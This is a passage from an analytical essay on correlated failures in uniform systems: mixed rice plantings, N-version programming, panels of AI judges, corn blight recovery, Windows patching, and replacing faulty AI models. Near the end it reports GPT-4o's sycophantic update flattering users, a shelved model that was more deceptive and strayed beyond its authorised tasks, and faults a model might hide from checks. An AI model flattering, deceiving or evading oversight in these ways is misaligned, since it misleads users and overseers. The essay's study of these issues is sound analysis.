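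The hedge fund losses of autumn 2026 are not a clear case either. Investors were selling shares in companies linked to AI, which does not mean that AI systems decided to sell. Hansen and Lee said in June 2026 that AI adoption was still early and its effects on whole markets had yet to appear. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on AI traders, found no large-scale studies of the combined effect of many such traders on a market.

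If AI systems did sell together, the cause could be hard to identify. Investigators could tell from prices and trading volumes, which Khandani and Lo used to study August 2007, that firms had sold together, but not whether their models had made the same forecast, reached the same limit or received the same faulty data. For that, they would need each firm's records of what its systems had read and why they had traded.

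## Does deliberate diversity prevent common failures?

Deliberate diversity can prevent many common failures, but only if the units differ in whatever makes them fail. Farmers in China protected rice that was vulnerable to a fungus by growing it among plants that resisted the fungus. But programmers who worked separately still made many of the same mistakes, and AI models from different companies do too. Diversity adds to the danger in some systems, where one failure is enough to cause harm and every extra part can fail.

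### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Rice blast is a fungal disease that spreads by airborne spores. Farmers in Yunnan, in south-western China, grow glutinous (sticky) rice that is susceptible to it. They had good reason to keep growing this rice because it is worth more than the hybrid rice that resists the disease (Berkelaar, 2004).

In 1998, farmers and scientists in five townships planted mixtures of rice varieties in all the rice fields, except for control plots with a single variety. The next year they did the same in ten townships, on 3,300 hectares according to *Feet of clay* (2007), a blog post on crop diversity. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) found that susceptible varieties had 94% less severe blast disease and yielded 89% more in the mixtures than when grown alone.

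Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the trial, describes fields with alternating rows of tall and short varieties. A spore from a diseased glutinous plant will often land on a hybrid plant, where it is unlikely to start a new infection. A later study by Fang, Zhou and colleagues, *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*, recommended 12 to 19 hybrid plants for each glutinous one, so that glutinous rice makes up only 5 to 7% of the crop. If spores landed at random, a fungus that spread from each diseased plant to 20 others in an all-glutinous field would spread to only one or two in this mixture.

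The mixture protected a small susceptible minority by surrounding it with resistant plants. The 89% gain applies only to the glutinous rice, although Fang and colleagues found that total yields also rose.

The trial lasted only two seasons, too short to test how long the hybrid's resistance would last. A blast strain that overcame that resistance could attack most of the plants in the field, as happened with the *Yr15* gene in British wheat. The trial may also have understated the benefit of mixing, because control plots in a district full of mixed fields probably received fewer spores than they would have in a uniform one.

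By 2002 farmers were using the method on more than 200,000 hectares. *Feet of clay* takes this growth as proof that the method works, though the high price of glutinous rice may also have encouraged farmers to adopt it. Mixing is harder where farmers harvest by machine. PANNA, an American group that campaigns against pesticides, notes that Chinese farmers could easily separate the two grains because they harvested by hand. Some American wheat farmers instead mix varieties that they can harvest and sell together.

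### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have tried to get similar protection in software through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson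 then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Many of these mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their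 results. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame for either mistake.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that voting still helped in this experiment, with groups of three versions on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold if the versions had failed independently, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

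Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The experiment did have limits. It used one problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. However, the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

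### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separate work can lead to shared failures. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and most programmers find the same ones hard. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

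average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual chance also includes the variance in failure probability across inputs, so versions fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half the inputs never cause a failure and each version has a 2% chance of failing on any input in the other half. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.5 × 0.02², or 0.02%, of inputs, which is twice the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the input must come from the half that can cause failures, so the other version's chance of failing is 2% instead of 1%.

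The table shows what happens when the difficulty is more concentrated. In every row, a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

| Inputs that cause failures | Chance that a version fails on them | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Half | 2% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

In the last row, voting makes failures slightly more common, because most versions get the hard inputs wrong and outvote those that get them right. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried a pattern they thought reasonable. Under that pattern, voting among five versions made failures about 100 times rarer, whereas they would have been more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions failed independently.

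Their model assumes that all the programmers work in similar ways. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Their extension replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose one method fails on 2% of one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while the second method does the reverse. Each fails on 1% of all inputs, but they never fail together. Designers therefore do better by choosing methods with different weaknesses than by relying on separate teams to produce them by chance.

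### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI has made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are AI models with tools for writing and testing software. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests.

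On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. The rest averaged more than 400 failures each, more than the average single program, so the benefit depended heavily on which programs were in the group.

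Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code written by 12 models for 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

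### One program with many memory layouts

Artificial diversity varies copies of the same program, so it does not require separate teams. Each copy differs in some detail that attackers rely on and users never notice. A common method is to randomise where the program keeps its code and data in memory. Many attacks work by making a program jump to a particular location. If that location differs between computers, an attack written for one will usually crash the program on another instead of taking it over.

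If the Slammer worm had needed to guess which of 256 memory layouts each vulnerable machine used, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 36 minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds, giving network operators time to block it. But 255 of every 256 guesses would have crashed the database they reached.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, based a defence of monoculture on randomised memory. In 2007 they held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), recommended going ahead. Experts can lock down one standard set-up carefully, which removes many of the mistakes that local administrators make. Attackers will then look for flaws in the software itself, which every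 computer shares, and randomised memory makes those flaws harder to exploit. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that combining a standard set-up with randomised memory was a sensible defence.

Splitting computers between several systems, as Geer and colleagues urged in 2003, can leave each system less well maintained. Suppose one carefully managed system has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, while four less carefully managed ones have a 3% chance each. If the break-ins are independent, the four systems together have an 11% chance of at least one break-in a year. An intruder who gets into one computer may then be able to use its trusted access to reach others on the network.

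The argument depends on how often attackers exploit badly configured computers. Participants in the workshop believed that such attacks were the most common kind, but had no data to confirm it. Randomising memory layout stops attacks only with some probability, and it replaces break-ins with crashes, which can be just as harmful in a system that must keep running. It would not have stopped Log4Shell, which misused a feature of the Log4j library and did not depend on memory layout.

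### Panels of AI models

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. This prevents a model from marking its own work, but in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine judges assessed other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and they gave similar models higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

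For example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Differences between models were also useful in training. When a small model labelled examples to train a larger one, the larger model improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This benefit may shrink, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only correlations. To establish the cause, they would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

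Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed panel gains from its variety. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth about

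k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For this panel the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

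Changing the prompts did not make up for the lack of variety. Rewording them hardly affected the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

Some shared errors may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The comparison with the best member is also a little unfair to the panel, because a user would already need to know many correct answers to identify that member. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may differ for newer ones.

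### When one failure is enough

Whether diversity helps depends on how many parts must fail before harm occurs. The table compares one model that fails 5% of the time with three models that each fail at that rate.

| Harm occurs if | One model | Three that fail independently | Three that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model fails | 5% | 14.3% | 5% |
| A majority fails | 5% | 0.7% | 5% |
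| All the models fail | 5% | 0.01% | 5% |

If three AI assistants built on different models can all read the same file, a thief has three ways to reach it, just as a second operating system gives an attacker another way in. Three AI monitors that can each stop a dangerous action are safer if they differ, because the action gets through only if all three miss it, and different monitors are less likely to make the same mistake. But each monitor may also raise false alarms, and a varied set will raise more of them than a set of identical monitors.

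Engineers can sometimes design a system so that a single failure causes only a delay. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals. If their results differ, the lights turn red, which is usually safe because it stops the trains. An accident then requires both programs to make the same mistake at once.

An organisation could similarly refer cases to a person when AI models disagree. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If people had answered the other 681 correctly, the overall error rate would have fallen from 28% to about 3%, but people would have had to answer more than two-thirds of the questions.

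Variety can also mean accepting weaker models. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone. The organisation also has to test and secure three suppliers' products.

Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320 aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and its system engineers, which it relied on to catch such mistakes. Separate teams might have avoided some of each other's programming errors, but they would all have worked from the same faulty requirements.

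## How did earlier systems recover, and could AI recover the same way?

American corn recovered from the 1970 blight within two years, and Windows users recovered from the worms of the early 2000s without giving up Windows. Both recovered mainly by substitution, replacing the failed variety or version with another, which does not necessarily increase diversity. AI companies can replace a model much faster than seed companies could replace a corn variety, but they have to notice the fault first, and they cannot replace copies that other people control.

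### The 1971 corn crop

Seed companies began 1971 with enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop, according to Shike. They could restart quickly because they still had normal versions of their inbred lines. Plants with Texas cytoplasm make no pollen, so breeders had to keep normal plants of each line to pollinate and multiply the sterile ones.

To make hybrid seed from the normal lines, the companies had to hire people to pull tassels again. They also grew more seed over the winter and sold new resistant hybrids without the usual lengthy tests. Even so, some farmers had to plant grain saved from an earlier hybrid crop, which generally yields less than fresh hybrid seed.

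The scarce resistant seed went largely where it was most needed. Bauer found that farmers in Illinois, Indiana, eastern Iowa and Missouri, where the blight had been severe in 1970, planted a larger share of it, while farmers in areas that had escaped serious damage planted more of the susceptible seed.

The US Department of Agriculture and NASA watched the crop from the air that summer. NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974) describes how aircraft photographed 210 sample areas in seven states every two weeks on infrared film, which shows healthy corn as bright red and sick corn as pink or grey. Observers on the ground checked about 1,800 fields. By mid-July the fungus had appeared in 600 counties, but in late August blight was moderate or severe on less than 20% of the corn acreage and severe on only about 5%.

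Bauer analysed the observations and concluded that the weather was the most important reason. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant ten days to two weeks early, so a large part of the crop was nearly mature before the fungus could do serious damage. Cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the fungus and helped the ears fill.

Resistant seed seems to have mattered more in some states. Poneleit and Evans, in *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test*, called it the main reason Kentucky had less trouble than in 1970. Most seed planted there had normal cytoplasm, and the fungus still severely damaged plants without it. Across the Corn Belt, sampled fields with Texas cytoplasm yielded 98 bushels per acre, compared with 113 for all sampled fields. Differences in land may explain part of this gap, because farmers did not plant the two kinds of seed evenly across the region.

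Plants with Texas cytoplasm lost up to about 16% of their expected yield in 1970. If these plants had made up half the crop in 1971 and suffered as badly again, the national loss would have been about 8%. The loss could have been higher, because the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier, or lower, because the resistant seed was concentrated where the risk was greatest. By this rough calculation, the replacement seed alone would have about halved the damage, and luck with the weather prevented much of the rest.

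American corn yields in 1971 were the highest on record. A forecast in *Agricultural Letter 1135* that season put the harvest at 5.3 billion bushels, 28% more than in 1970. By the spring of 1972 seed companies had replaced Texas cytoplasm, and race T was no longer a problem. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* credits the recovery to timely research by public institutions. Companies learned from that research what to replace, but they still needed one season of good weather while they produced enough seed.

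### Did corn become more diverse?

Seed companies removed the trait that had caused the epidemic, but they mostly replaced one widely shared cytoplasm with another. The evidence on whether the rest of the plant's genes became more diverse is mixed. The National Research Council reports that the six most popular inbred lines accounted for 71% of the land planted with hybrids in 1969 and 43% in 1980. These figures come from a survey by Donald Duvick, the chief corn breeder at Pioneer.

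The fall looks large, but new lines may be close relatives of the old ones. Stephen Smith, also of Pioneer, compared proteins from 138 hybrids sold in 1986 with those from hybrids sold in 1981 and found the same amount of genetic diversity in both years. Five years is a short time in plant breeding, so this doesn't rule out a gain over a longer period. Other researchers found that the stock of breeding lines hardly changed between 1970 and 1975 and that two sources still dominated it afterwards.

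Later studies do not suggest that corn breeders diversified. *Comprehensive genotyping of the USA national maize inbred seed bank* cites a finding that most of the formerly protected commercial lines released over three decades fell into six groups, each represented by one well-known public line. According to *Genomic prediction for the Germplasm Enhancement of Maize project*, American commercial breeders mostly reuse their own best lines and bring in little from outside.

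The most detailed figures come from *Evolution of population structure in a commercial European hybrid dent maize breeding* (Kadoumi, Heslot and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 84,841 lines from forty years of one company's breeding in Europe. The breeders make hybrids by crossing lines from two separate groups. The two groups became more different from each other, but the lines within each group became more alike. A modern hybrid may therefore have very different parents and still closely resemble another company's hybrid.

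None of this shows that another epidemic is likely, because these studies measured general similarity and not a shared susceptibility.

### Four safeguards for a uniform crop

Most corn breeders in Duvick's survey were not worried. Only 5% thought genetic vulnerability was a serious problem in corn, and 64% thought it was not serious. Duvick concluded that they expected to produce resistant varieties quickly enough to prevent heavy losses. The industry relied on four safeguards:

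- **Turnover.** Farmers regularly change varieties, so a pathogen has limited time to adapt to any one of them. A successful variety stays in wide use for about seven years.
- **Early warning.** Breeders look for new diseases and tell each other about them.
- **Reserves.** Breeders keep many advanced lines that farmers are not yet growing.
- **Rapid deployment.** Seed companies can bring in breeding material from anywhere in the world and multiply it.

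Smith told Heistad that uniform fields may be less dangerous than they seem if breeders have diverse enough stocks in reserve. Critics feared that those stocks were too narrow. Less than 1% of American hybrid corn had any ancestry from outside North America.

Each safeguard can also fail. Turnover did not remove Texas cytoplasm in the 1960s, because breeders transferred it to new lines. Early warning works only if people act on it, and Duvick himself discounted the reports from the Philippines in 1965. Rapid deployment depends on a large seed industry, which many poorer countries lack.

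Farmers may not want the replacement either. After the bean rust epidemic of 1981 and 1982, government scientists tested 1,118 bean samples from the national collection, and breeders released two lines of pinto bean that resisted 33 races of the fungus. Several years later, even after a second, milder epidemic in 1987, farmers still planted susceptible varieties on 40% of the pinto bean land in Colorado and nearby parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

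### How Windows became safer

After the worms of 2003, Microsoft changed the settings of Windows computers and the way they got patches, but it did not make the computers much more diverse. Windows XP already had a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network connections, but Microsoft had left it switched off. According to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, the firewall would have protected users against the worms Nimda, Blaster and Sasser. Many people never noticed it, and those who turned it on found that it blocked things they wanted to do.

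Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster* (2003) reported that, within days of Blaster's appearance, a Microsoft director said the company would start shipping Windows XP with the firewall on. Existing users got the change a year later in a large free update called Service Pack 2. Microsoft also closed unused network ports. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) warned that the update might interfere with some programs and advised people to back up their data before installing it.

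A firewall protects a computer even if its owner never installs the patch, because the worm cannot reach the flaw. In the model of worm growth, installing firewalls reduces N, the number of vulnerable machines, just as replacing Windows with another system would, and is much cheaper.

Automatic updates made a large difference. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues cite a study of 300 million users of Microsoft's update service. Before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, fewer than 5% of users had every earlier patch. Afterwards, 90% did, and 80% received a new patch within a day. But the study could not count people who had turned the service off.

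### Why patches still take so long

Nappa and colleagues measured patching on 8.4 million Windows computers, using data from security software on those machines. They followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, such as web browsers and document readers. Patching half of the vulnerable machines took 45 days on average. Programs that updated silently reached that halfway point in 27 days, compared with 41 for those that needed the user's help. When attackers first had a working exploit, typically no more than 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch.

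The last few machines took much longer to update. Only about a quarter of updates reached 95% of vulnerable machines during the study. Chrome, which updates itself, took 447 days to reach that level. An earlier study had found 97% of Chrome browsers up to date within three weeks, but it counted only browsers that people were using. Old copies that nobody opens can still be dangerous if an attacker finds a way to start them.

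One computer may also contain the same flaw several times. Half of the machines in the study had two copies of Adobe's Flash, one in the browser and one inside another Adobe product. When two programs shared a flaw, their patches typically came out 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart. The first patch could show attackers how to exploit the program that was still unpatched. A computer could also become vulnerable again if its owner installed a product containing the old code.

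Worms can also interfere with repairs. Asghari and colleagues note that Conficker turned off Windows updates and blocked access to security websites. Conficker infections declined even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP machines.

Slow patching persists in organisations with professional staff. *The Unpatchables* (Ethembabaoglu, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that local governments are especially likely to keep running unpatched systems when patches exist. A March 2026 analysis of 10,000 organisations by the security company Qualys, as summarised by Aviatrix, another security company, found that they were fixing 6.5 times as many flaws as in 2022, but 63% of critical flaws were still unpatched after a week, up from 56%. Both companies sell security products, but the finding fits the earlier research.

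### The cost of fast repair

Sending every patch to every computer at once may not be best. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the patching study, points out a conflict between security and reliability. Fast updates leave attackers less time, but they also leave developers less time to find out whether an update will break something.

A faulty CrowdStrike update showed the danger on 19 July 2024. The company's security software received frequent small updates that described new threats. One update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and it crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

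CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed often could not stay on long enough to receive the correction through the same update system, so staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. It took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

Many of CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to run a slightly older version of the main program as a precaution. This did not help, because CrowdStrike sent its small updates to everyone at the same time. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines first and waited an hour, it might have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

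How long to wait depends on the risk of an attack in the meantime. Suppose an update has a probability b of being faulty, and a faulty update does harm B to a machine. Each day without the update, attackers have a probability a of breaking in and doing harm A. If others will discover any fault during a wait of w days, waiting is worthwhile when

w·a·A < b·B

Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, and a faulty update does as much harm as an attack. If the daily chance of an attack is one in 10,000, it is worth waiting up to ten days to install an update. If attacks are already spreading and the daily chance is one in 100, the limit is about two and a half hours. This calculation also assumes that someone installs the update early, since nobody will discover the fault if everyone waits.

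### What substitution requires

These cases suggest four conditions for recovery by substitution. People have to notice the fault and find out roughly what causes it. A replacement without the fault has to exist. Someone has to produce and install it before the harm becomes too great. Users also have to accept it.

The third condition is a race. If a fault starts in one unit and the number of affected units doubles every d hours, it reaches all N units after about

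T = d × log₂N

hours. Noticing the fault, getting a replacement and installing it must together take less time than T. Slammer, with about 75,000 vulnerable machines and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, left a little over two minutes. If a fault reaches every unit at once, as a bad update can, substitution cannot prevent the failure and can only shorten it.

The table applies the four conditions to crops and computers, and to an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers.

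| Condition | Corn, 1970–72 | Gros Michel bananas | Windows worms | AI model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the fault | Yes, but after companies had produced the 1970 seed | Yes, decades before the switch | Yes, before each worm appeared | Quickly if it is obvious, perhaps never if it is hidden |
| A sound replacement exists | Normal cytoplasm | Cavendish, which resisted race 1 but not TR4 | A patch | Often an earlier version |
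| Replacement is fast enough | Not in 1970, partly in 1971, yes in 1972 | Yes, because exporters could keep moving to new land | Not for machines whose owners delayed | Hours or days |
| Users accept it | Yes | Only once clean land was scarce | Mostly, though some turned updates off | Not always |

Corn had an advantage not shown in the table, because farmers buy new hybrid seed every year. The whole crop was due for replacement in the spring anyway, whereas a banana plantation or a computer stays as it is until someone decides to change it.

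### Withdrawing a version of GPT-4o

OpenAI has already recovered from a fault by substituting one version of a model for another. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. None of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had to install anything.

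All four conditions held. Users noticed the flattery and posted examples online, the previous version was still available, OpenAI controlled every copy in ChatGPT, and there was little resistance to the change.

However, OpenAI had released the sycophantic version partly because users in a limited trial rated it well. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI thought training on users' approval of individual answers had probably contributed to the sycophancy. When users like a fault, their preferences can help it spread, and they may be less willing to give it up.

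### When users want the old model back

GPT-4o was harder to remove a few months later. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they had arranged their work around the old model and others because they missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Users' response to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that better test scores may not be enough to make a replacement acceptable. Banana exporters similarly worried that shoppers would reject fruit that looked or tasted different from what they knew. OpenAI was not withdrawing GPT-4o because of an emergency, so the case does not show that users could stop a company from removing a dangerous model.

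Businesses have a more practical reason to resist switching models. A company that has written and tested its instructions for one model must retest them on the next. It may prefer a known fault to unknown ones, much as operators of critical systems delay installing patches. In an emergency it might have to skip most of the testing, as seed companies did with the new hybrids of 1971.

### Stopping a model before release

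A model is easier to replace before customers start using it. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

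Customers kept using older models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The new model's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is encouraging, but those tests did not compare it with the shelved model. OpenAI had an advantage over the seed companies of the 1960s because it was testing for a kind of fault it already knew about.

### Replacements with the same fault

A replacement is useful only if it lacks the fault. Suppose each of two models has a probability p of having some flaw, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the first model turns out to have the flaw, the chance that the second has it too is

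p + ρ(1 − p)

If two models each fail 5% of the time and the first has just failed, the chance that the second also fails is 5% if their failures are independent, but more than 52% if the correlation between their failures is 0.5. A customer who switches models after a failure therefore needs to know how similar the replacement is to the failed model in the respects that led to the failure.

An earlier version from the same developer is a good replacement when a recent change caused the fault, as with the sycophantic update. It may not help if the fault comes from training data or methods that the developer has used for years. A later version could also inherit a hidden trait if the developer trained it on the failed model's output. A rival's model may be safer, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

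The rival also needs enough computing capacity. If a supplier with 40% of the market had to shut down its models, the others would have to handle two-thirds more work (0.4 divided by 0.6). They might have to ration access. Seed companies faced a similar shortage when they had enough resistant seed for only half a crop. Restoring an earlier version of a model avoids this problem because the earlier version can run on the same machines.

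### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot make people replace a model they have already downloaded. It can publish a better version and ask them to switch, but it may not know who has the old one, and the research on Windows suggests that many people will keep it. If people stopped using a faulty model at the rate at which Conficker infections declined, 37% a year, about a tenth of the copies would still be in use after five years. The rate could be much faster, since people often switch to better models, or slower for models built into equipment.

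Some users may not know that they have the model, because a company can adapt it, rename it and put it in a product, as developers did with Log4j. A user who replaces one copy might bring the fault back by installing another product that contains the model.

Downloaded models can also help with recovery because they keep working if a supplier's service stops, and a faulty central update cannot change them. A hospital might keep one in reserve for essential tasks, provided it tests the model regularly and the model does not share the fault that caused the emergency.

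### Faults that stay hidden

Substitution cannot begin until someone notices a fault, and widespread use can make faults easier to notice. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a developer that tests 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. After release, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about 10,000 examples, and if the fault is as obvious as flattery, someone will report it.

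Many AI faults are hard to recognise from a single case. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether the model made a mistake, and each employer sees only its own decisions. The harm could continue for years before anyone compared enough results to find a pattern.

A small amount of diversity can make a shared failure easier to detect. In 1970, the Williams family's field of normal corn in Indiana gave other farmers a healthy crop to compare with their own. An employer could similarly send a random 5% of applications to a different model or to human reviewers, and investigate when the results differ. This could reveal a shared mistake in time to replace the model, though it would not protect the other 95% of applications from that mistake.

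A comparison like this could still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances or that the model hides from checks. The developer might then unknowingly restore an earlier version with the same fault.
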